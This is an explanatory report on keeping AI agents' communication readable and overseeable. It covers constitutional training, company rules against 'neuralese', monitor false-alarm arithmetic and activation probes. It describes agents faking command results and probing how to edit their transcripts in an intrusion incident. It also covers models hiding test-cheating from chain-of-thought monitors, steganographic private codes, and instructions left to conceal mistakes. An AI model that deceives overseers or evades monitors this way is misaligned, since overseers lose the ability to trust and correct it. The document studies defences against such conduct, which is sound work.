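Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method, constitutional AI, in December 2022. They wanted to train a model to handle harmful requests well without paying people to label thousands of harmful answers. The same steps can train a model to follow a rule about communication.

Suppose a coding agent is working on a shop's website with a second agent, which will release the new version. The refund test keeps failing, so the first agent switches it off and has to tell the second. After days of working together, the agents have a shorthand in which "RT0 K9" means that the refund test is off and someone must fix refunds before the release. The developer's constitution has a principle against such shorthand: "Write to other agents so that a person who has not followed the task can understand you."

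Training starts with critique and revision. The model writes its usual message, "RT0 K9". The software then prompts the model to criticise the message against the principle, and the model writes that an outsider would not know what either part means. The software next prompts for a new version, and the model writes, "The refund test was failing, so I switched it off. Please fix refunds before the release." The developer collects many such revisions and trains the original model to write the revised message straight away. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles, picked one at random for each critique, and had the model revise each answer up to four times.

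The next stage uses comparisons. The model writes two messages for the same situation, and a grader, which is also a language model, reads a principle and estimates the probability that one message follows it better than the other. These estimates become the training data for a reward model, which gives each message a score r. It learns scores that fit

P(A is better than B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the function that turns a probe's sum into a probability. If the grader prefers the paragraph to the shorthand with a probability of 0.9, the scores should differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

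Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to write messages with high scores. A penalty of strength β keeps it close to its starting point, much like the penalty for leaving human language. If training reached its optimum, the probability of each message would be proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(r/β).

Suppose the model still writes "RT0 K9" 80 percent of the time at the start of this stage and the paragraph 20 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, the score difference of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the paragraph by 81, so after training the model writes it about 95 percent of the time. But agents also earn rewards for other things. If short messages brought an extra reward of 1.5, the difference would shrink to 0.7 and the model would write the paragraph only about half the time. So another reward can cancel most of a principle's effect, even when the principle is in the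 constitution and the grader applies it correctly.

Too much training on the scores causes a different problem. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models added stock reassurances to most of their replies to harmful prompts, telling people that they were valued and cared for. The models learned to do this because the reward model scored such phrases highly. A model overtrained on readability might similarly pad its messages with friendly explanations that look clear but contain little that the recipient needs.

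### How developers use constitutions in 2026

The 2022 constitution was a short list of instructions to a grader. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes in more than 20,000 words the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Askell and Carlsmith wrote it mainly for Claude to read. It is the final authority on how Claude should behave, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it.

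Anthropic uses the constitution at several points in training. The model first learns to predict invented stories and documents about Claude, then examples of an AI behaving well in conversations and tasks. Reinforcement learning then rewards behaviour that fits the intended character. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models write much of this material, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, good responses, and rankings of possible responses.

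For the refund test, this could mean training the model on a story about an agent whose clear handover note let a person catch a mistake, then on example conversations in which an agent in a hurry still explains what it switched off. A grader would score the model for following the rule only after the model had many chances to learn why the rule exists.

Askell and Carlsmith prefer to cultivate judgement, and to explain the rules they do impose, because in Anthropic's experience training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change its broader picture of what kind of entity it is. They give the example of a model that must always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this does the person no good. Such a model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

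They also say a firm rule is better than judgement when mistakes are very costly, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Readable communication seems to meet these conditions better than most subjects do. An agent that decides case by case whether its overseers need to understand a message is making the judgement the overseers want to check.

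Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution for Anthropic's main, generally available models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. They also warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, because training is difficult.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI on readable communication

The most explicit rule is in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company published as a draft on 14 September 2026. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. According to Scribner, the draft bars Microsoft's models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli quotes Microsoft's reason: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." *Microsoft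 floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that the models may not hide their reasoning or resist being shut down.

It is too early to know whether the rule works. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft was not yet using the principles to train its models. The company planned to collect public comments, publish a revised code towards the end of the year and use it to guide its models from 2027. On 8 December, Scribner still called the code a draft.

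What the rule forbids depends on the definition of "neuralese". If the word means only communication in vectors, the rule allows "RT0 K9". Microsoft's definition also includes anything hidden from people or unintelligible to them, so under it the rule would forbid that message. This broader definition fits the company's stated reason better, but it is harder to grade against. Agents have to use some technical terms and abbreviations, and someone has to decide which readers must be able to understand them.

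Baronchelli cites a 2025 research agenda that distinguishes neuralese from encoded reasoning, meaning text that carries something other than its apparent content. The agenda divides encoded reasoning into drift away from ordinary language, steganography (hiding a message inside innocent text) and reasoning in alien concepts. A grader would probably notice drift but would have trouble with steganography, because the visible text is meant to read well.

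Anthropic is less concerned with the form of a message. It wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, and it does not want Claude to collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. When Claude exchanges messages with other agents, the constitution's test is whether the people Claude works for would approve of a message if they understood it fully. Claude should also write clear instructions to other agents.

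Under that test, an honest "RT0 K9" might be acceptable, since the shop's owners might well approve of what it means. A well-written paragraph that asks a colleague to conceal the switched-off test would fail. Microsoft's ban on neuralese, taken alone, would reject the first message and allow the second. Anthropic's test is therefore closer to what matters for safety, but a grader can apply it only to messages the grader already understands. Microsoft's ban is easier to check, and it helps keep messages understandable.

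OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 editions, the chain of thought is a hidden message that guides the answer, and users see at most a summary of it. Under the spec, agents should also stay within the scope people have agreed to and tell them about side effects. A coding agent that switched off a test without telling them would break that rule, whatever language it used with another agent. OpenAI couldn't easily adopt a rule about how private reasoning should read, because training a model to follow it would mean grading the chain of thought, which the company tries not to do.

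### What a grader can judge

The refund test example has had an easy answer so far, because the grader only had to choose between a clear paragraph and an obvious code. But the agents could also give ordinary words a private meaning, as the agents in Baronchelli's experiments did with "red" and "green", or send a latent message.

| Message about the refund test | What an outside reader learns | Grader's likely verdict |
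|---|---|---|
| The clear paragraph | The test is off and refunds need fixing | Acceptable |
| "RT0 K9" | Nothing | Not acceptable |
| "The refund test is clean", where the agents say "clean" for a test that is off | That the test passed, which is false | Acceptable |
| A 20-token cache | Nothing | No verdict on the content |

The grader gets the third message wrong because it judges whether the sentence looks readable. A stricter procedure would test whether a reader can understand it. The developer could show the message to a model with no history of the task, ask whether the refund test is running and whether refunds work, and check the answers against the record of what the agent did. A model given the paragraph would get both right. A model given "RT0 K9" would have to guess, and one given the "clean" message would confidently get at least one wrong, so the test would catch that message.

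Comparing messages with a log only works for facts that someone has recorded. No log shows whether the agent switched off the test to save time or because it expected nobody to notice. The record also has to be genuine. Baronchelli notes that, according to Microsoft, agents in the Hugging Face intrusion looked into how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. A grader should therefore use a log that the agents can't write to.

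A readable message can also be harmful. According to Scribner, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some of its models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that, and these summaries contained the instructions. A rule that required only readable language would have allowed them. But because the instructions were readable, people could find them and see what was wrong, which might not have been possible if the instructions had been written as vectors.

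In a model such as Qwen3-8B, a 20-token latent message takes up nearly 3 MB of cache. The grader can tell only who sent the message and that it is not text. That is enough if the rule bans all latent messages, and a few lines of ordinary software could enforce such a ban without a grader. But if the rule allows latent messages that people would approve of, the grader must also work out what this one means, and it lacks the evidence to do so.

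Suppose an activation translator describes the cache as "a discussion of tests for an online payment feature". That would be typical of current translators, which get the subject right much more often than the details. The description would be the same whether the sender had admitted switching off the test or had claimed that it passed, so the grader would give each message a probability of 0.5. The difference in score would be ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero, so training would teach the model nothing about honesty in this channel. If the translator invented a detail, training would reward or penalize the model for something it had not sent.

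### Decisions that the model does not make

Training on a constitution can change a model's behaviour only where the model has a choice. An agent that can send either a paragraph or a code can learn to send the paragraph, and an agent with one tool for sending text and another for sending its cache can learn to use the text tool. But a model built like Coconut can't stop its hidden states from being fed back in, because the software that runs it does this. Similarly, in a system such as LatentMAS, the developer's program copies one agent's cache to the next.

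The alarm over OpenAI's Astra, which Hashim explained for general readers, concerned a decision of this kind, which only OpenAI's engineers could reverse.

Microsoft's ban on reasoning in neuralese is therefore ambiguous as an instruction to a model. Every language model does some reasoning in vectors within a single pass, so the rule can't mean that a model must write down everything it computes. The rule makes more sense as a promise by Microsoft about what it will build, but then it needs a limit that engineers can measure, such as a maximum opaque serial depth. It also needs someone outside the training process to check compliance, because a model could fully follow a constitution while its developer doubled the amount of reasoning that nobody can read.

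### How a penalty can teach concealment

Training rewards what the grader sees, which may differ from what the developer wants. If a model is penalized whenever it writes about taking a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat the tests, and had a second model monitor its chain of thought. The monitor caught most of the cheating when its verdicts did not affect training. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the trained model eventually learned to cheat without revealing that intention.

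Google accidentally produced the same effect in a small training run reported alongside Gemini 4 Argon, where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell sharply, but the share of shortcuts that it left unmentioned more than tripled. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

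A small calculation shows how a well-meant penalty produces this result. Suppose a model earns 0.6 on average for honest work and 0.9 for taking a shortcut. The grader flags 95 percent of shortcuts that the model mentions and 10 percent of those it doesn't, and each flag costs the model a penalty of λ. Its average reward is then:

- 0.6 for honest work
- 0.9 − 0.95λ for a shortcut that it mentions
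- 0.9 − 0.1λ for a shortcut that it keeps quiet about

With λ at 0.5, these come to 0.6, about 0.43 and 0.85, so the hidden shortcut has the highest reward. Open shortcuts stop being worthwhile once λ exceeds about 0.32, but hidden ones remain worthwhile until it exceeds 3. Any penalty between those values gets rid of the shortcuts an overseer could have read about and leaves the hidden ones. If the grader never catches a hidden shortcut, no penalty is large enough to deter it. The developer would do better to increase the reward for honest work, or to find evidence of shortcuts in the model's actions.

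The same arithmetic applies to a readability rule. If agents gain from using a private code and the grader fails only messages that look strange, training will favour codes made of ordinary sentences. Agents would write "The refund test is clean" instead of "RT0 K9" as code for the same thing. An overseer would be worse off, because someone reading the shorthand could at least tell that they were missing something.

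Vectors make the problem worse because each one has thousands of numbers that training can adjust in tiny steps. If a developer uses an activation translator to grade latent messages during training, agents earn a reward for vectors whose descriptions sound harmless. If the grader is a probe, the training algorithm can calculate exactly how to change each number to lower the probe's score. Over time, nearly every message would pass the translator or probe, and the developer would lose a tool that worked before it was used in training.

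Developers can keep the translator out of training and use it only to audit the finished model. This weakens the pressure on the model to conceal but doesn't remove it, because a developer who audits ten versions and keeps the one with the most reassuring descriptions is still selecting for reassuring descriptions. But choosing one version out of ten supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of selection, while a training run adjusts the model after every batch of messages. An occasional audit is therefore much less likely to teach concealment than training with the translator, provided the developer fixes the cause of a bad result rather than training until the result goes away.

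Developers could also grade the messages an agent sends to its colleagues but not its private reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful as evidence. Training on the messages would probably still affect the reasoning somewhat, but it would avoid the direct penalty that caused the damage in Google's run.

### The case for training on reasons

Supporters of constitutions can reply that these experiments penalised a symptom, while a constitution is supposed to change the motive. Google's run gave the model a lower score for discussing shortcuts without explaining why shortcuts were bad. Askell and Carlsmith's argument about unexplained rules gives a reason to expect trouble from that kind of training. If a model learns to write neat paragraphs because a monitor penalises anything else, it may learn that its job is to satisfy monitors. Using stories, examples and reasons to teach the model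 that people need to check its work may lead it to write clearly even where there is no grader.

Related research gives this reply some support, because training on written principles changed models' behaviour well beyond the training examples. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles against covert behaviour and reason about them before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

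This result is harder to interpret than it looks. After training, the models more often remarked that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested. The training also put some pressure on the chain of thought, because it used examples of reasoning that applied the principles. And the tests measured how often models acted covertly, not whether agents write to each other in a way that people can follow.

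Claude's record is a reason for caution about relying on a constitution to make models communicate readably. Anthropic trains its models on a constitution that asks for visible reasoning to reflect the true reasoning, yet Claude Mythos 5 wrote some illegible reasoning during training. The constitution may still have had an effect, since nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained without it. Illegible reasoning can also be honest. But the illegible text came from training environments that rewarded success and probably didn't reward readability, which is what one would expect if that reward influenced the model more than the constitution did.

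Supporters also argue that, however well the training works, a published constitution commits the company as well as the model. If Microsoft keeps the ban on neuralese in its final code, its engineers will need to change the code or explain themselves before building a model that reasons at length in vectors. Anthropic aims to keep all its training consistent with its constitution, which gives its staff a similar reason to fix a training environment that rewards unreadable notes. These commitments are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own document, but if it does so publicly, outsiders will at least know that something has changed.

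A direct test of constitutional training would compare two copies of a model, one trained with a rule about readable messages and one without. Both would work in teams under the conditions that produced "@D8fB", with pressure to be brief and time to discuss strategy between rounds. New readers, including some whose judgements had played no part in training, would then answer questions about the messages. The researchers would also need to run some teams with no sign that they were being watched, and count how often messages that read well misled the new readers about what the agents were doing.

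## Whether oversight keeps up with more agents and stronger models

Agents that write clearly can still be hard to supervise if they send more messages, send larger ones, or become more capable than their overseer. Extra computing power helps overseers check more messages. Larger messages make each check slower and more prone to false alarms. A more capable sender is the hardest to deal with, because it may write a message that the overseer can read but still misjudge.

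The number of messages is likely to grow quickly. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents could plausibly come to interact with each other more than people interact with each other or with agents. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,200 can form nearly 720,000. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for a computer system with limited capacity made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

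### A million messages a day

Suppose a company's agents exchange a million messages a day, and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will find nine or ten of the harmful messages, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the company needs more than 100 full-time reviewers.

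Nearly all alarms are false because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one. Catching every harmful message would mean finding only one more every two days than the current detector does, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would spare reviewers 9,000 alarms a day.

These numbers are also based on an optimistic detection rate. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that performed only as well as the *AgentDecept* probe for falsified claims would find about two of the ten harmful messages.

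Adding a second reviewer changes the cost. Suppose this reviewer is an AI model that reads messages for one cent each, catches 90 percent of the harmful ones it sees and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. The table compares daily figures for three ways of using it.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages found | False alarms | Staff time (hours) | Cost of AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.5 | 10,000 | 834 | none |
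| AI reviewer alone | 9 | 20,000 | 1,667 | $10,000 |
| Detector, then AI reviewer | 8.6 | 200 | 17 | $100 |

Using the detector and the AI reviewer in sequence misses one more harmful message a day than using the detector alone, but two or three people can then handle the alarms. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If the AI reviewer also flagged half of the harmless messages that the detector flagged, 5,000 false alarms would remain.

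### When a sample is enough

Reading a random sample uses even fewer resources and works well for common problems. If 1 percent of messages use a private code, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. Sampling works badly for rare problems. If ten of a million messages are harmful, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any, and the overseer would have to read about 260,000 messages to raise that chance to 95 percent.

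An overseer can therefore use sampling to find out whether agents have picked up a bad habit, but can't rely on it to stop a single dangerous message. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a habit that turns up in one sampled agent is probably present in many others. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on one software project, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code.

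### Larger messages

Suppose a probe scores each token of a latent message separately and wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. If its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, of harmless 500-token messages. If four agents each add 500 harmless tokens to a shared cache, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 18 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent would require a stricter threshold, at which the probe flags only one harmless token in about 200,000, but it would then miss more harmful tokens.

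Translating messages into words costs more than running the detector. Describing every position of a 500-token message with a natural language autoencoder takes about 250,000 tokens, even at one layer. At $1 per million tokens, translating a million such messages a day would cost $250,000, while translating only those the detector flagged would cost about $2,500. An overseer of latent messages would therefore depend heavily on the detector and would never see a translation of any message it missed.

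### Reading agents' messages after the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 illustrates how much work it takes to read agents' communication at scale, even when all of it is text. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on a shared message board, and roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, one person reading full time would have needed more than 30 years to read them all.

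The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This work used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

The analysis contained serious errors. One AI agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make deceptive behaviour look innocent. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

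The agents' local vocabulary also confused the investigators. They first took PHASEONE for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also quote a message about "binding the forge" that they admit they don't understand. These agents used English words and showed no sign of trying to confuse human readers.

The records were also not fully reliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of at least one command. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An early automated search for deception had missed the faking entirely, and a later search designed to find it still missed a case the investigators knew about.

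Random sampling helped the investigators check how complete their records were. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them, and found that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI later estimated that the first set covered roughly 30 percent of it and supplied a larger set. With that set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 new random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent. With one message in 100 untraced, nearly 5 percent of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set.

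All this evidence was text. The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of "activation" or "interpretability" in METR's 91 pages. The case therefore does not test whether activation methods would have helped. It does suggest that the investigation would have been much harder if the agents had exchanged caches, since interpreting a cache requires the exact model that produced it, which the investigators could not use.

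### An alarm that someone acts on

Reading messages afterwards can't prevent harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations in which the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from a test on a known incident. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, which may have improved the result. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and a correct alarm is much less useful among 10,000 false ones than among ten.

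An alarm also does not guarantee a response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent using such a board a month earlier, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the boards were.

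When one of its most severe alerts fires, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. How practical this is depends on the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, if each alert took the full 30 minutes, about 200 would be open at any moment with the detector alone. Adding the AI reviewer would reduce that to about four. OpenAI wants to eventually shut down severe cases automatically, and then every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

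### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

A company can handle more messages by hiring more reviewers or buying more computing power, but neither helps much if the sender can outwit every reviewer. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people learned useful things from an unreliable chatbot, but the chatbot was not trying to mislead them. Researchers have since studied contests in which the stronger side tries to defeat oversight.

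Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four such games. One side, the Guard, tries to keep control, and the other, the Houdini, tries to get around it. From the results, the researchers gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it predicts the Guard's chance of winning as

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

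where E_H and E_G are the two sides' ratings at that game. Equal ratings give a 50 percent chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9 percent.

The researchers then compared skill at each game with general capability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They theorize that a model below some minimum capability can't play the game at all, that skill then rises in a straight line as capability increases, and that it levels off once the model has mastered the game. The slope of that line matters most for oversight, because if Guards gain more from extra capability than Houdinis do, oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

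The table gives the estimated success rates when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general capability.

| Game | Guard's task | Who gained from greater capability | Guard's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both, Guards more | 13.5 |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guards only | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor finds a hidden flaw in a program | Mostly Houdinis | 10.0 |
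| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | Guards only | 9.4 |

Debate's 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The figures are extrapolated from the fitted lines and rest on simplified games in which researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave. Role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it looks, because more capable models were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at hiding it.

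These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and adding steps helps only if each one is already likely to succeed. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general capability, and Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With three equal steps, all three succeed 56 percent of the time. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps only 6 percent.

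The risk of losing control also accumulates over repeated contests. If a single loss means losing control for good, and the overseer has a 1 percent chance of losing each contest, the chance of still being in control falls to one-half after 69 contests. A deployment with many agents could reach that number quickly.

### What carries over to latent messages

In all four games the Guard reads text or program code, so none of the success rates applies directly to vectors. Backdoor Code is the closest parallel because the Guard sees each program without its comments and has to infer the program's purpose from how it operates, much as a reader of activations must. Extra capability helped Guards least in this game.

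The advice of Engels and colleagues on choosing a form of oversight does carry over. The overseer should start with an advantage and gain more than its opponent as both become more capable. Some checks on latent messages do well by this standard. A sender can't use persuasion to get past an authentication code, however clever it is. Comparing a receiver's decisions with and without a message works even if the overseer can't understand the message. But somebody still has to judge whether the change in the decision was harmful, and a more capable sender has the same advantage there as it does in text.

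Unlike the Guards, an overseer of activations can look inside the sender as well as at its output. How much that helps against stronger systems depends on whether larger models are easier or harder to read.

### Activation methods and model size

The best evidence for improvement comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), in which Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families. Their six sets of examples covered false statements, harmful requests, hidden instructions and similar problems. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, such as a true statement that someone served in the United States Army and a false one that they served in the Marine Corps.

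They measured a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 family, with a million labelled examples, the error fell from 0.18 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. It roughly followed

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about 14 percent. In the other families the reduction ranged from 7 to 24 percent.

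Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. The probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labeled examples to get halfway from guessing to its best score, and the probe on the largest needed 240. Labels for deception are scarce, so needing fewer of them could matter more to an overseer than the lower final error.

The improvement is still slow compared with what an overseer of a million messages needs. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an error of 0.18 catches about 15 percent of harmful messages at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and one with an error of 0.056 catches about 47 percent. Catching 95 percent would take an error of about 0.0025. If error fell 14 percent with each doubling in model size, the 72-billion-parameter model would have to double about 20 times to reach that, becoming more than a million times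 as large. This is not a forecast, because the examples were deliberately hard and some model families improve faster, but size alone is unlikely to solve the false-alarm problem.

Not every study finds that probes improve steadily with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well probes could recover a fact the model had just read. Accuracy was near chance in models with 160 and 410 million parameters, much better at 1 billion, and roughly flat above that. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found no usable sign of made-up answers in the activations of models below 400 million parameters. In models above 410 million, the confidence shown in the output was a better indicator of made-up answers than probes were, although a probe could give a warning before the model wrote anything.

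Overseers may also be able to detect a problem without being able to fix it. *Detection Without Correction* tried to turn made-up answers into true ones by steering the activations in seven models, and never succeeded. *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models and reports that signs of made-up answers are clearer in larger models but harder to remove.

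A larger model understands text better, so its activations may give probes more information about the text it is processing but no more about its own plans. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with monitors that had to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors received the activations the model had produced while answering. Others received activations from the same model as it processed a copy of the exchange that the researchers had paraphrased, reformatted or introduced as a replay.

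The original activations raised the AUROC only slightly, by at most 0.014 over the best altered copy, in models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. The advantage was notably larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed what the model did. So a capable reader could have gotten most of the information these monitors used from the transcript. A latent message may have no transcript to replay, and these results don't show how well a monitor would do with only the activations.

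### AI assistants that read activations

No team of people could read the activations behind a million messages, so some researchers want AI assistants to do it. Schwettmann (2025) represents the research organisation Transluce, and her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes its approach of training specialised oversight agents on very large amounts of safety data so that they keep pace with the systems they check. Such an agent would need to be better than the overseen model only at finding problems in it. The talk reports no measurements of whether this works.

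Existing measurements are mixed. Descriptions of activations helped Anthropic's AI auditor find a planted goal, but in Denamganaï's tests they were far worse than the transcript for working out the details of a conversation.

Better training has so far done little to change this. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked on oracles, the models that answer questions about activations. They trained them on text the studied model had written, improved the training conversations and supplied activations from more layers. The oracles became noticeably more convenient to use, but their abilities improved only marginally. The team aimed to reduce made-up and vague answers, which take up a lot of people's time at scale because a person has to follow up each one.

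If an assistant could flag its own doubtful answers, people could check only those. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) explains that this is difficult, citing other researchers' finding that signs of uncertainty in a model's activations don't show up in the confidence it expresses in writing. A developer may therefore have to measure an assistant's reliability from outside.

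### Who checks the assistant

An AI assistant that reads for an overseer also needs oversight. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, and about 5 percent of the agents they were investigating ran on the same model. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents working together might make it more inclined to side with the agents.

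A second assistant that checks the first reduces the risk only if the two fail in different ways. If each misses 10 percent of harmful messages independently, 1 percent will get past both. If they are copies of one model and 80 percent of their misses are the same, 8 percent will. Anthropic's experiments, in which copies of a model kept making the same choices, suggest that an overseer should expect a figure closer to 8 percent. Using models from different companies should help, although most have learned from much of the same text.

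Overlapping assignments make dishonesty easier to catch. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts had partial, overlapping views, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. An overseer could likewise give several assistants overlapping sets of activations and look for disagreements, although this would not expose assistants that all told the same lie.

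The chain of checkers has to end with a check that doesn't depend on another model's judgement. One option is to plant messages whose contents the overseer knows, such as the made-up facts in the audit of LatentMAS. If an assistant correctly reports 100 out of 100 planted messages, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than 3 percent of such messages wrong. The planted messages have to look like real ones, because a dishonest assistant that recognised them could report them correctly and lie about the rest. The test covers only facts, because nobody yet knows how to plant a motive in a vector and be sure it is there.

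## Whether developers should allow unreadable channels

Overseers can check vectors in several ways, but so far they learn less from any of these than from reading text. Developers therefore have to decide whether to build systems that reason or communicate in vectors. Some researchers want companies to rule this out, while others would permit it up to a measured limit. Some people at OpenAI would rather stop treating readable text as essential and develop better tools for reading a model's internal states.

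The public debate is mainly about latent reasoning, because the reports about OpenAI's Astra set off most of it. Latent messages between agents raise similar questions, but fewer proposals cover them.

### What developers would gain

The best-supported benefit is speed. LatentMAS teams answered about four times as fast as teams exchanging text, but were only slightly more accurate. The added speed would let a company serve more people with the same computers.

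*What is neuralese?* argues that nobody has really demonstrated the theoretical benefits of latent reasoning. If so, developers would lose little by giving it up today. But that could change quickly, and a rule that companies follow only while they lose nothing by it offers little protection.

In his September essay, Pachocki writes that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing critical computer systems. A developer could use the same argument to justify an unreadable design that makes a defensive agent faster. However, operators have particular reason to check an agent with access to critical systems, and Pachocki warns against letting defence become an excuse for recklessness.

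### The argument for avoiding unreadable channels

Opponents worry most about losing evidence of intent. Without readable reasoning, an overseer can judge a model only by what it does, and the model may behave well just because it expects a test.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an example from Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Some agents had faked the recorded results of their commands. He argues that if they could have reasoned at length in vectors, they could have planned an elaborate false record without leaving any sign of the plan in their written reasoning. The researcher Alex Mallen adds that models which reason privately for long enough may come to use concepts people don't have. By then, returning to natural language could be very expensive for a company.

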